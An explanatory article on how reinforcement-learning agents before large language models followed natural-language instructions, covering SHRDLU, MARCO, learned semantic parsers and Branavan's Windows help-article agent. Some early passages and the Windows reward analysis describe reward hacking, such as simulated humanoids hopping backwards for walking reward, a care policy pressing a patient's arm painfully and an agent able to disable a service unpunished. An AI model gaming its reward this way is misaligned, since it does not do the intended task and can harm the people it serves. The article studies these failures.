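# Natural-language instructions as task specifications for reinforcement-learning agents before large language models

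## What does it mean to give a learning agent its task in words?

In artificial intelligence, instruction following is the problem of building an agent that carries out an instruction given as a sentence. The agent may be a simulated figure in a maze or a robot arm above a table, and the instruction may be as short as "go to the red hat". From the 2000s until about 2021, researchers increasingly used agents that learned by trial and error or by copying examples, and that knew little English beyond what they learned in this training. "Task specification" is a broader term for whatever determines which outcomes or behaviours count as doing the task, and a numerical score, a demonstration or a picture of the finished state can serve as one. The question behind most of this work is how far an instruction alone could specify a task.

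### Reinforcement learning in brief

Many of these agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives numbers called rewards, and changes its behaviour so as to collect more of them. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, set the problem out in the standard way, as a Markov decision process ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to that step. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected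 return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Of these ingredients, the designer uses R to specify the task. With a different R, the same algorithm in the same world learns a different task. Imitation learning replaces R with trajectories, which are records of the states and actions of someone who can already do the task. The algorithm fits a policy to these demonstrations, which serve as the task specification.

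### Why a sentence looked easier than a reward function

Writing R by hand takes expertise and much trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of methods that automate this work, describes a trade-off. A reward given only on completion matches the designer's intention well, but an agent that starts by acting at random may almost never complete the task, so it gets almost nothing to learn from. Rewards for partial progress speed up learning, but the agent can collect them without doing the task. The study found that in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, scripted figures could earn at least three quarters of the standard reward for walking or crawling by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch once pressed on the arm with more than 3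 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

Researchers call this reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), who call a reward function hackable when an agent that learns to score higher on it can do worse on the true reward. By that standard, few reward functions in practical use are entirely safe. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which learning systems surprised their builders, gives a household example. The designer wants a clean house with everything in its place but rewards a robot for reducing visible clutter, so the robot hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

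People tell or show each other what they want rather than writing reward functions, and Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) gave this as their reason for working on English commands in *From Language to Goals*. A sentence takes little effort to write and needs no programmer. A modest vocabulary can also be recombined to describe tasks that nobody has listed in advance, which is why Luketina and colleagues saw specifying new goals quickly as one of the central promises of language.

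An agent can't use a sentence directly as a reward function, because a reward function takes in a state and returns a number. Something has to link the word "ladder" to the ladders in the agent's camera image. Researchers call this link grounding. Language models can now write reward code from a description of the task, but the description still leaves much of the reward function unspecified. In a run that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces, a model wrote eight reward functions for training a robot arm to press a button. The policy trained on the best one succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded.

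### Three places where words can enter

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a room five squares long, with a red ladder on the leftmost square and a blue ladder on the rightmost. It can step left or right, and the episode (one attempt at the task) ends when it reaches a ladder. In other episodes, the ladders swap places. The instruction, l, is "go to the red ladder".

One way to use the sentence is to translate it into a plan. A semantic parser, a program that turns sentences into formal expressions, might produce go-to(x), where x is red and x is a ladder. A planner then searches for a matching object, finds it on the leftmost square, and outputs two steps to the left. This works only if the planner has a model of the room that lists each object's kind and colour in the same terms the parser uses.

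The words can also go directly into the policy, making it a language-conditioned policy, π(a | s, l), which takes both the view of the room, s, and the sentence, l, as input. After training, the probability of "left" is close to 1 for "go to the red ladder" and close to 0 for "go to the blue ladder". If the two instructions are equally common and the room looks the same under both, a policy π(a | s) without access to l can choose the correct ladder at most half of the time on average.

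Or the words can fix the reward. Write G(l) for the goal set, the set of states that satisfy instruction l. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, use the same notion under another symbol. The simplest instruction reward is then

r(s, l) = 1 if s is in G(l), and 0 otherwise.

In the ladder room, G(l) contains every state in which the agent stands on the red ladder's square. With γ = 0.9, walking straight there takes two steps and gives a return of 0.9. If the agent's first step is in the wrong direction, the trip takes four steps and the return falls to 0.9³, or about 0.73. Going to the blue ladder gives a return of 0. The agent can then learn the task by ordinary reinforcement learning.

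A goal set usually has many members. Bahdanau and colleagues draw four arrangements that all satisfy "build an L-like shape from red blocks", with the shape in a different position and orientation each time and the blue blocks scattered differently. All four receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't capture any preference the speaker had among them. Some instructions don't describe an end state. "Avoid the scorpion", an example from Luketina and colleagues, restricts the whole path, so its reward must depend on more than where the agent finishes.

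Researchers disagreed about whether instructions should determine the agent's policy or its reward. Fu and colleagues argued for the reward, using the command "go to the fruit bowl" as an example. A detector that recognises a fruit bowl in the agent's view would serve as the reward in any house, while the right sequence of turns and steps changes with the floor plan. But a reward function does not specify which actions to take, so the agent has to learn a new policy in each new house. Fu and colleagues grant that time or safety constraints may rule this out, in which case a ready-made policy is better.

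### Where the meaning came from

A typical system of the late 2010s combined the routes, using r(s, l) during training and keeping only π(a | s, l) afterwards. This makes it easy to misjudge what the sentence contributed. Before the first episode in the ladder room, the string "red" has no meaning for the network. It comes to pick out red ladders because the programmer's code rewards reaching a red ladder whenever the string appears. If the code had mistakenly rewarded reaching the blue ladder, the agent would have learned just as smoothly to walk to the blue ladder on the command "go to the red ladder", and its score would have been perfect.

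Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*. For the instruction "pick the pink striped ladder", the simulated rooms might hold a pink striped ladder that brings a positive reward, and a plain pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush that each bring a negative one. The agent learns much of what the words mean from the wrong objects. The plain ladder helps it distinguish "striped" from "pink", and the chair helps it distinguish "ladder" from both.

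In most of these systems, the sentence specified which task the trained agent should do, but the agent had learned what the sentence meant from a separate reward or set of demonstrations. Fu and colleagues divide earlier language-conditioned policies in the same way. Some research groups trained theirs to copy action sequences paired with sentences. Others rewarded the agent for completing the task, which required a hand-designed completion detector for the training tasks. Bahdanau and colleagues go further, saying that to reward obedience the designer needs "a full interpreter of the instruction language", one that can check any admissible sentence against any state of the environment. Writing such a program requires working out by hand what the instructions mean, so some researchers, including Bahdanau and colleagues, tried to learn the reward from examples.

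The designer therefore still had to specify rewards, but wrote one checking program for a small language instead of a reward function for each task. This saves work when the language can express many tasks, as in one of the grid worlds that Bahdanau and colleagues built, which had 990 possible instructions. However, it does not ensure that the checking program agrees with what a person would mean by the same words.

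### SHRDLU and the hand-coded vocabulary

This history usually starts with SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd built at MIT between 1968 and 1970. Winograd (1971) described it in a technical report, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, but later researchers generally cite the version published in 1972. A user typed English to a simulated robot that had one hand, an eye and a table of toy blocks. When told to pick up a big red block that had a green block on top of it, the program cleared a space for the green block, moved it there and then lifted the red one. When told to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three, it replied that it did not understand which one the user meant.

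Winograd wrote the meaning of each word in SHRDLU as a piece of program, and the system learned none of these meanings from reward or demonstration. A cube was a block with equal dimensions. "Pick up" led to one procedure for a single object and another for several, so "pick up all of your toys" meant packing them into the box. The procedure for grasping checked whether the hand already held something and, if it did, set up the subgoal of getting rid of it. This is a pure case of translating an instruction into a plan, and SHRDLU had the advantage of a complete and correct record of where every block stood.

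Hermann and colleagues object that the program could not learn new concepts. This is slightly unfair, since a user could explain that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and then order one built. But new words had to be defined using old ones, which all depended on Winograd's code. In a 1991 interview Winograd said that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line and had never tried to make the program good enough to hand to somebody else. Extending it to a kitchen or a street would have meant coding the new words and objects by hand. Learning offered a way to get the link between words and things from data.

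### The period before large language models

Luketina and colleagues divide later research by whether the agent needed the text. In language-conditional reinforcement learning, the text is a necessary part of the problem because it either states the goal or, as in a text adventure game, makes up the observations and actions. In language-assisted reinforcement learning, the text only makes a task easier to learn, as when Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012) built a program that used the manual for the strategy game *Civilization II* to help it play. The two categories overlap, but instructions that define a task belong to the language-conditional one. Most of the work the survey covers, in both categories, used template language, which is sentences generated from a small grammar and word list, because human sentences were expensive to collect and reinforcement learning needed so many attempts.

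"Before large language models" refers to where an agent's knowledge of language came from. Until about 2021, an agent typically learned its vocabulary from scratch in its own training tasks, or at most started with word or sentence representations trained on other text. Later agents got most of their language from a large model trained on internet text. The boundary is not sharp, because some systems already used pre-trained sentence representations in 2019, and Luketina and colleagues were urging others to do the same.

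- **1971–1972:** Winograd publishes SHRDLU.
- **2004:** Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues give English advice to a reinforcement learner in simulated robot soccer.
- **2006:** MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers publish *Walk the Talk*, on following written route instructions.
- **2009:** Branavan and colleagues use reward to train a system that maps instructions to actions.
- **2011:** Chen and Mooney learn to interpret navigation instructions from observed examples.
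- **2015:** MacGlashan and colleagues translate English commands into reward functions.
- **2016:** Mei, Bansal and Walter train a neural network to turn route instructions directly into actions.
- **2017:** Hermann and colleagues train agents on template instructions in a simulated 3D world.
- **2018:** Anderson and colleagues introduce vision-and-language navigation, with human-written directions through real buildings. Bahdanau and colleagues replace the programmed reward with a learned one.
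- **2019:** Luketina and colleagues survey the field and call for wider use of pre-trained language models.
- **About 2021:** Researchers begin to build instruction-following agents on large pre-trained models.

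## How did early systems translate directions into plans?

Most instruction-following systems of the 2000s, like SHRDLU before them, translated a sentence into a formal expression and then executed it. But researchers now tested them on directions that people had written for other people, which included mistakes and omissions. *Walk the Talk* (MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers, 2006) presents one of the best-documented examples, MARCO, a program that follows written directions through indoor spaces.

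### From sentence to action in MARCO

MARCO's syntax parser first splits a direction such as "turn to face the green hallway" into a tree and labels each branch with the phrase's role in a route. The top of the tree is a turn, which consists of the verb "turn" and a purpose, "to face the green hallway". Within the purpose, the parser labels "hallway" as a path and "green" as its appearance.

A second module rewrites the tree as a content frame, a nested table of attributes and values. It drops word order, punctuation and spelling variants, and ties each word to a numbered sense in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A third module turns the frame into an action with a stopping condition:

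Turn(until = (object = Path, appear = Green, side = Front, dist = 0:))

The expression means that the agent should keep turning until a green path lies in front of it. The entry "0:" means any distance from zero upwards, so the green floor may begin at the agent's feet or further off. The sentence is also ambiguous about this. The condition plays the same role as the goal set G(l), but it describes views instead of states. MARCO's executor turns the agent one step at a time and checks the condition against each new view.

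Following a whole route takes only a few more actions. Travel moves the agent along a path, Verify compares a view with a description, and Declare-goal ends the attempt. Handling the steps people leave out is harder. "Take the blue path to the chair" becomes a single Travel action, which requires a blue path straight ahead. If the path is off to one side, the agent has to turn first, although the instruction doesn't mention turning. If the path runs both ways, the agent has to look in one direction and turn around if it sees no chair. MARCO infers these missing steps from the conditions attached to each action.

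### What the 61 per cent measured

To test the program, MacMahon and his colleagues had six people explore three virtual buildings on a screen and then type, from memory, directions between seven positions in each. Each building had forty locations, with furniture at some intersections and different flooring in each long hallway. The directions differed a good deal between writers. *Human and Automated Indoor Route Instruction Following* (MacMahon and Stankiewicz, 2006) includes several samples for a single route. One consists almost entirely of turns and step counts, while others refer to a coat rack, a lamp or a red brick intersection.

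The writers produced 786 texts, of which 682 remained after the researchers removed practice routes, duplicates and empty entries. Another 36 people tried to follow them. They stopped at the right place on 69 per cent of trials, against 61 per cent for MARCO. With its inferred actions switched off, MARCO managed 28 per cent. The followers also rated each text from 1 to 6, and the results vary widely with the rating:

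| Follower | All texts | Rated 2.5 or below | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 33% | 85% |
| MARCO | 61% | 16% | 84% |
| MARCO without inferred travel | 42% | 0% | 66% |
| MARCO without inferred turns | 32% | 2% | 52% |
| MARCO without either | 28% | 1% | 46% |

Even the directions that people rated most highly left out so much that a literal reading failed more than half the time.

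The 61 per cent comes with several qualifications. MARCO received each view of the buildings as an ordered list of text tokens rather than an image. The tokens, such as "Cement, Easel, Cement, Butterfly, Wood, Butterfly", named the floors, furniture and wall pictures in sight. MARCO still had to infer that a place where two paths end is a corner, but it didn't have to recognise an easel visually.

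The experiment also did not test the parser, because the researchers supplied parse trees they had checked by hand. MacMahon (2007), in *Following Natural Language Route Instructions*, later tested it. Success fell from 67 per cent with corrected trees to 51 per cent when the parser processed directions for a building absent from its training data, and to 38 per cent when it processed directions by a new writer. One of the six writers used "twice" in more than half of his directions, while the other five never used it.

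The rest of the program also worked better on directions from the original six writers than on anyone else's. MacMahon collected two more sets of directions from 24 new people. Given corrected trees for all three sets, MARCO reached the goal on 66 per cent of the original set, 46 per cent of the second and 32 per cent of the third, while human followers' success rate fell only from 68 to 64 to 59 per cent. MacMahon had adjusted the program after studying the second set but made no changes for the third, so 32 per cent is probably the fairest estimate of how well it would have followed a stranger's directions.

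Some of the failures were the writers' fault. For 179 of the 1,522 texts in the three sets, most of the human followers ended up at the same wrong place, and in 81 of those cases MARCO also went there on at least one run. The scoring counted these as failures, but a person or program could follow such a text exactly and still miss the goal, because the text specified a different task from the one the writer intended.

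MacMahon and Stankiewicz also looked at 118 texts on which MARCO did far worse than people. They traced 50 of the failures to combining information from separate sentences and 28 to interpreting phrases, but only 8 to the meaning of single words. Fixing the phrase errors meant writing more rules by hand. An earlier project by Bugmann and colleagues, which MacMahon and his co-authors describe, suggests how much a robot's success depended on translation. A robot in a model town reached its goal on 63 per cent of routes when people translated the spoken directions into its commands, but only 14 per cent of the automatic translations would have got it there.

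### Learning the translation from observed routes

In *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations*, Chen and Mooney (2011) replaced the hand-written translation rules with learned ones. They split the directions from MARCO's three buildings into single sentences. Each training example held a sentence, the actions human followers had taken in response, and a description of the surroundings. It didn't include the plan the sentence expressed, and several plans could fit the same actions. If a follower turns left and ends up facing a sofa, the sentence might have been "turn left" or "face the sofa".

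The system therefore started with an overfull plan, which listed every landmark in view after each action, and deleted whatever the sentence didn't seem to mention. To decide what to keep, it scored each word or two-word phrase w against each fragment of a plan g:

Score(w, g) = p(g | w) − p(g | not w)

Suppose "sofa in front" appears in 80 per cent of the plans whose sentence contains "sofa" and in 10 per cent of the others. The score is the difference, 0.7, which is above the system's threshold of 0.4, so the pair enters its dictionary. A word like "the" scores close to zero with every fragment, because each fragment is about as common in plans whose sentence contains "the" as in the others. The system then used an existing learning algorithm to train a semantic parser on the sentences and their trimmed plans.

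Chen and Mooney trained their system on two buildings and tested it on the third. The agent ended in the right position for 54.4 per cent of single sentences but only 16.2 per cent of complete directions, which averaged five sentences and could fail on any one of them. MARCO scored 77.9 per cent on single sentences and 55.7 per cent on complete directions. Training the parser on hand-written plans rather than guessed ones raised the result for complete directions to 26.2 per cent, so errors in guessing the plans account for only part of the gap with MARCO. The learned system still relied on MARCO's executor to carry out its plans.

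Chen and Mooney point out that the MARCO team had tuned their program on this same data, whereas a learned parser could move to another language or building without new rules. The objection is fair, given how MARCO did with new writers. But their test changed only the building, so the parser had trained on sentences by the same six people.

Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, did without the intermediate step of guessing a plan for each training sentence. Their parser produced expressions in lambda calculus, a notation for functions, in which a noun stands for a set of things on the map. "Chair" is λx.chair(x), the set of all chairs, and "blue hall" is λx.hall(x) ∧ blue(x), the set of things that are both halls and blue. "Move to the chair" becomes

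λa.move(a) ∧ to(a, ιx.chair(x))

This expression describes the action sequences a that are moves and that lead to the chair. The symbol ι indicates one particular chair, which the system chose based on how near it was and whether it was in front of the agent.

During training, the system proposed many expressions for a sentence, executed them, and learned from those whose actions passed a check. One version of the check required the same route as the human follower's, and another required only the same final position. The weaker check lowered accuracy only slightly, from 65.3 to 64.3 per cent of sentences and from 31.9 to 30.9 per cent of complete directions. The best earlier learned system got about 20 per cent of complete directions right. However, Artzi and Zettlemoyer gave their parser 141 dictionary entries to start with, which they wrote by labelling 12 sets of directions.

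Executing expressions while parsing also helped with ambiguous words. The people who wrote the directions used "chair" for chairs, sofas and barstools, and the system could discard a reading that matched nothing in the surroundings. But reaching the right place didn't prove that the system had read the sentence correctly. On a cleaned-up version of the data, the parser trained on full routes brought the agent to the right position for 79 per cent of test sentences, but it produced exactly the right expression for only 51 per cent of a smaller annotated sample. Exact agreement is a strict standard, and directions contain enough redundancy that a partly wrong reading can still lead the agent to the right place.

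### Matching phrases to objects and paths

A forklift driver who hears "put the pallet on the truck" has to decide which pallet and which truck. Tellex, Kollar and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, treated this as a problem of probability. Their system divides the command into an event ("put"), two objects ("the pallet" and "the truck") and a place ("on" the truck). For each part it needs a grounding, γ, which may be an object or place on the map or a path for the robot to take. A second variable, φ, is true if the grounding matches the words. The system searches for the set of groundings, Γ, that makes it most probable that every match is correct:

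p(all φ true | command, Γ) = (1/Z) × Ψ₁ × Ψ₂ × Ψ₃ × Ψ₄

Each Ψ scores how well one part of the command fits its grounding, and Z scales the product of these scores to a probability. For "on", the score can take into account whether the lower object supports the upper one, and training determines how much that counts. The scores are arranged according to the grammar of the command. In "go to the pallet on the truck", the words "on the truck" identify the pallet, so the system connects them differently than it would in "put the pallet on the truck", where they give the destination.

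To get training data, Tellex and colleagues showed 45 people videos of a simulated forklift and asked them to type a command for each. The researchers then marked by hand which object or place each phrase referred to, and took the robot's paths from the simulator's log. In the final test, new viewers watched the forklift's response to each command and judged whether it had carried the command out. They judged that it had for 47 per cent of the test commands, and for 63 per cent of the 30 in which the system had most confidence. Both figures relied on people to divide the commands into phrases. When this was done automatically, the figure for the top 30 was 54 per cent. A version with random scores got 28 per cent. Because higher confidence went with better results, the researchers suggest that a robot could use its confidence to decide when to ask before acting.

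All these systems were built on the assumption that words name predicates (properties or relations that are true or false of things) in a world already described in symbols. Tellex and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption. *Generalized Grounding Graphs* (2017), a later account of their framework, says that it learns meanings from perceptual features instead of symbols but needs more supervision. However, the forklift's features still came from a map that already gave the location, shape and name of every object.

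### Readable plans and fixed vocabularies

One advantage of the symbols was that they could be checked. Anyone who knows the notation can read MARCO's Turn expression and spot a misunderstanding before the agent moves. Formal expressions can also contain the control structures of a computer program. In *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands to a Robot Control System* (2012), Matuszek, Herbst and colleagues trained a parser to translate English into a small programming language with loops, counting and conditions. "Go to the third junction and take a right" becomes a loop that moves the robot forward to a junction three times, followed by a right turn. The program mentions no fixed location, so the robot can run it in a building it has no map of.

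The system learned from sentences that experts had paired with the correct programs. In an unfamiliar simulated building, the robot followed 66 per cent of short routes and 49 per cent of longer ones, whose directions averaged five sentences. Matuszek and colleagues counted a trial as a failure if the robot reached the goal by the wrong route, a stricter standard than MARCO's.

Early systems were limited by their vocabularies. Matuszek and colleagues translated directions into a language with about two dozen terms, for things like rooms, hallways, junctions and turns, but none for a chair or a colour. "Stop at the chair" couldn't be translated, and more training sentences wouldn't help, because somebody would have to add the term and write a detector for it. The forklift system had no way to represent "don't pick up the pallet", and it did badly with "parallel", a word that occurred only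 twice in its data. Fixed definitions also caused problems. MARCO rejected an L-shaped corner that a writer had called a dead end, because the corner didn't meet MARCO's definition of a dead end.

MARCO could handle an unknown word more easily if the word was related to one it recognized. When told to "face the futon", it looked up "futon" in WordNet, found the broader term "couch" and turned until it saw a couch. Its parser could also infer from the grammar of "turn onto the grue hall" that "grue" probably describes the hall's appearance, but the agent still had no way to tell which hall was grue.

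Large language models now do much of the translation. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024) explains that researchers rarely have enough commands paired with formulas to train a parser, and most recent systems use language models to make up for the shortage. The formulas are often in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Matching words to a fixed list of symbols remained a separate problem. In the system that *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) presents, the phrases a language model extracts from a sentence don't always match the planner's predicates, so a further step has to link "call the support robot" to the planner's term for that action.

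Newer systems can do without the fixed list. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes one in which a language model makes up object names for the formula, such as "blue_sofa" for "the blue one", and models trained on images and text find the object in what the robot sees. This system can handle both unlisted objects and raw images, although a mistake by either kind of model can still spoil the result. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) present a method for robots with little computing power. It breaks the translation into questions with a fixed choice of answers, and it works with propositions that were absent from its training data. They keep a formal language so that a robot can carry out its task with guaranteed correctness, but the guarantee applies only to the formula and doesn't prevent the robot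 from carrying out a mistranslated one.

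## How did agents learn what words mean from reward?

Chen and Mooney's parser learned from records of people following each sentence, and Artzi and Zettlemoyer's needed at least the position where those people had stopped. Collecting such records takes a lot of human work. But a computer program can often try out an instruction itself and observe the result. From 2009, researchers used such results as rewards from which an agent could learn what the words meant.

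### Advice for soccer players

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues had earlier connected English and reinforcement learning more loosely in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004). They trained three simulated soccer players to keep the ball away from two opponents on a small pitch, rewarding them for every moment they kept it. The players learned to estimate the value of each action, such as holding the ball or passing to a particular teammate, and usually chose the action with the highest value. A person could influence this choice with advice, such as to hold the ball when no opponent is within 8 metres. The program added 2 to the value of an action that the advice recommended and subtracted 2 from the value of one it warned against. Because the players kept adjusting their own estimates, they could in principle learn to override bad advice.

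The advice about holding the ball consistently helped the players keep it longer, while advice against passing along the edges of the pitch didn't reliably help. The researchers gave the players all four pieces of advice in CLANG, a formal language for coaching simulated teams, rather than in English. They tested the translation from English separately, and their learned parser translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly. The advice also didn't define the task, since the players' goal was to keep the ball whether or not they received advice.

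### Choosing a command and the words for it

In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, Branavan, Chen and colleagues (2009) gave their agent tasks defined only by text. The agent had to follow articles from Microsoft's help website on a computer running Windows 2000. One sentence reads "click Run, and press OK after typing secpol.msc in the open box". The agent has to left-click Run, type the file name into the box, and then left-click OK, even though the sentence mentions OK before the typing.

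Before each command, the agent is in what the researchers call a mapping state:

s = (E, d, j, W)

E is the state of the environment, which here means a list of the buttons, menus and other objects on the screen, with their labels and other properties. The article is d, the number of the current sentence is j, and W is the set of words in that sentence that the agent has already dealt with. The agent then chooses an action:

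a = (c, R, W′)

The command c is a left-click, right-click, double-click or typing. R specifies the object it applies to and any text to type, and W′ is the words that the command is supposed to carry out. For the first command in the example, W′ might be "click Run". Those words then join W, the set of words the agent can't use again. The agent assigns words that describe no command, such as "and", to an empty command, and moves to the next sentence once it has used every word in the current one.

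Because the words are part of the action, the agent learns to divide a sentence into instructions while it learns to carry them out. It can also follow the instructions within a sentence out of order, and its choices record which words it connected with which command.

The policy gives each possible action a probability:

p(a | s; θ) = exp(θ · φ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(θ · φ(s, a′))

φ(s, a) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe action a in state s. θ contains a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum θ · φ(s, a) is the action's score. Researchers call this a log-linear policy because the logarithm of the probability is linear in the weights, apart from the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The Windows agent had 4,438 features. Many of them paired a word with a command, such as "click" with a left-click. Others measured how closely a word's spelling matched an object's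 label, or recorded whether the object had just appeared on the screen.

### The policy-gradient update

In training, the agent works through an article by sampling actions from its policy and executing them. The resulting history h, which is the full sequence of states and actions, receives a reward r(h). The aim is to find the weights that maximise the expected reward:

V(θ) = Σₕ r(h) p(h | θ)

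The probability of a history is a product of two sorts of terms: the probabilities that the policy gave to the agent's actions, and the probabilities that Windows would respond as it did. Only the policy's terms depend on θ. The derivative of any probability p equals p times the derivative of log p, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the terms for Windows drop out:

∂V/∂θ = E[ r(h) Σₜ ∂ log p(aₜ | sₜ; θ)/∂θ ]

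The agent therefore doesn't need a model of how Windows works, as long as it can try commands and receive rewards. This matters in an environment as large as Windows, where Branavan and colleagues recorded 13,088 different states.

For a log-linear policy, the derivative of log p is simply the features of the chosen action minus the average features of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging over every possible history would take far too long, so the agent uses a single sampled history as a rough estimate. The update is

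θ ← θ + α r(h) Σₜ [ φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Σₐ′ p(a′ | sₜ; θ) φ(sₜ, a′) ]

where α, the learning rate, controls the size of the step. Branavan (2012), in *Grounding Linguistic Analysis in Control Applications*, a doctoral thesis, works through the derivation in full.

An example with made-up numbers shows what the update does. The sentence is "click Run", and the agent has three candidate actions, each described by two features. The first feature is 1 if the object's label matches the word "Run", and the second is 1 if the agent pairs "click" with a left-click. Both weights start at 0, so each action has a probability of one third, and each feature averages 2/3 across the actions.

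| Action | Features | Probability at the start | After a reward of 0.6 for left-clicking Run | After a reward of −1 for left-clicking Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-click Run | 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Left-click Help | 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Right-click Run | 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Suppose the agent left-clicks Run and receives a reward of 0.6. Each feature of this action exceeds the average by 1/3, so with α = 1 both weights rise by 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, which makes the correct action slightly more likely.

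Suppose the agent starts again, left-clicks Help and receives −1. The label feature was 2/3 below average, so its weight rises to 0.67. The left-click feature was 1/3 above average, so its weight falls to −0.33. Clicking Help becomes much less likely, as it should, but the most likely action is now a right-click on Run, because the update also penalised left-clicking, which was the correct part of the action. Other attempts, in which left-clicking leads to a good reward, have to raise that weight again. In the real experiment, one reward covered a whole article with about ten commands, which made it even harder to tell which commands were wrong.

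### A reward for matching words

The obvious reward, for fixing the problem that the article describes, would have required a way to check whether the problem was fixed. Branavan and his co-authors considered such a check a difficult systems problem in itself.

The Windows reward instead checked whether the agent could continue. People who have clicked on the wrong thing often notice because the next instruction mentions a button that isn't there. In the same way, the program looked for at least one word in the next sentence that matched the label of an object on the screen. For an article with sentences u₁ to uₗ, Branavan defines the reward as the sum, for every sentence uᵢ except the last, of

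(|W| / |uᵢ|) × (1 − n / |uᵢ|) if a word in the next sentence matches an object, and −1 if none does.

|uᵢ| is the number of words in the sentence, |W| is how many of them the agent assigned to real commands, and n is the number of commands it executed. Suppose the agent assigns 9 of the 12 words in the "Run" sentence to its three commands. If the next sentence has a match, the reward for this one is 9/12 × (1 − 3/12), or about 0.56. The formula favours using many of the words and few commands.

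This check detects mistakes that take the agent to the wrong window, unless something there matches the next sentence, but it can't detect mistakes that leave the right labels on the screen. For example, if one sentence of an article says to set a service to "Automatic" and the next says to click OK, an agent that chooses "Disabled" still sees an OK button, so it gets the same reward as one that followed the instruction.

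The check also doesn't cover what the agent does for the last sentence, since no sentence comes after it. One article ends with "Set the remote registry service to start automatically and then start the service". An agent could open the right window and then disable the service without losing any reward. The update would even make those final commands more likely, because it multiplies the reward for the article by the features of every action in the history. The agent could still learn the right commands for such a sentence if similar words came up earlier in other articles, where the next sentence provided a check.

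### What the agents learned from the text

The researchers used 70 of their 128 articles for training, 18 for choosing settings and 40 for the final test. They scored the test by comparing the agent's commands with sequences that people had written, so mistakes that the reward missed would still lower the score.

| Training | Commands correct | Sentences correct | Articles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
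| None, left-click on each object named | 28.7% | 19.7% | 10.0% |
| Word-matching reward | 64.7% | 59.0% | 37.5% |
| Word-matching reward, with 20 of the 70 articles annotated | 72.3% | 70.2% | 47.5% |
| All 70 articles annotated | 75.6% | 71.4% | 52.5% |

For the annotated articles, the researchers used the same algorithm but gave a reward of 1 if the whole history matched the annotation and 0 if it didn't. The expected reward is then the probability of the annotated sequence, so increasing it amounts to imitation learning.

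Carrying out 64.7 per cent of commands correctly is a good result, given how little the word-matching reward checked. The agent completed 15 of the 40 test articles, compared with 21 when trained with full annotation, but with so few articles the difference was not statistically significant. The agent completed a smaller share of articles than of commands because one wrong click can make all the later commands in an article impossible.

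The agent was less reliable at identifying which words specified each command. In the articles it completed correctly, it matched 81.9 per cent of the words to the right command, compared with 99.1 per cent with full annotation. The reward may have contributed, since it increased with every word the agent assigned to a command, even if the word was unrelated to that command.

Branavan and his co-authors also tested the method on Crossblock, an online puzzle in which the player clears a grid by drawing lines through a fixed number of squares at a time. Players had written tutorials for 50 puzzles, using phrases like "the bottom four from the second column from the left". Here a program could easily check for success. The agent received −1 if it could no longer clear the grid. If it solved the puzzle, it received a positive reward, which was larger the more of the tutorial's words it had used.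 It solved 45.3 per cent of the test puzzles, compared with 63.0 per cent with full annotation and 11.1 per cent for random legal moves.

The researchers then trained a version of the agent without text features. It solved 34 per cent of the puzzles, about three quarters of the original agent's score, so the tutorials helped but the agent could do much of the task without them. Every puzzle has the same goal, an empty grid, so the tutorial, like the advice in soccer, doesn't specify the task. In Windows, by contrast, an agent without the article would have no way of knowing which problem to fix. Later researchers applied the same test to tasks where the instruction was supposed to be necessary.

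### Instructions that leave out steps

Some help articles include instructions like "open control panel" without listing the clicks required (Start, then Settings, then Control Panel). The 2009 agent assumed that the text described each command explicitly, so it carried out only 2.2 per cent of such instructions correctly.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Branavan, Zettlemoyer and Barzilay (2010) let the agent execute commands that didn't correspond to any words. The agent had an average of 27 possible commands at each step, too many to consider every sequence, so it needed information about where a command might lead. During training, it stored each change it observed, such as the menu that appeared after a click on Start. If it had seen the Control Panel icon after clicking on Start and Settings, it could use this when an article mentioned the control panel. New features described the screens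 that a command could lead to, including the highest reward the agent could expect to reach from there and how many commands that would take.

The researchers tested this agent on 60 new articles, each with at least one instruction that left out steps. These instructions required about three commands on average. The agent carried out 61.5 per cent of these instructions correctly and completed 28.3 per cent of the articles, while the 2009 agent completed none. On the original 40 articles, it got 79.3 per cent of commands right, compared with 64.7 per cent for the 2009 agent.

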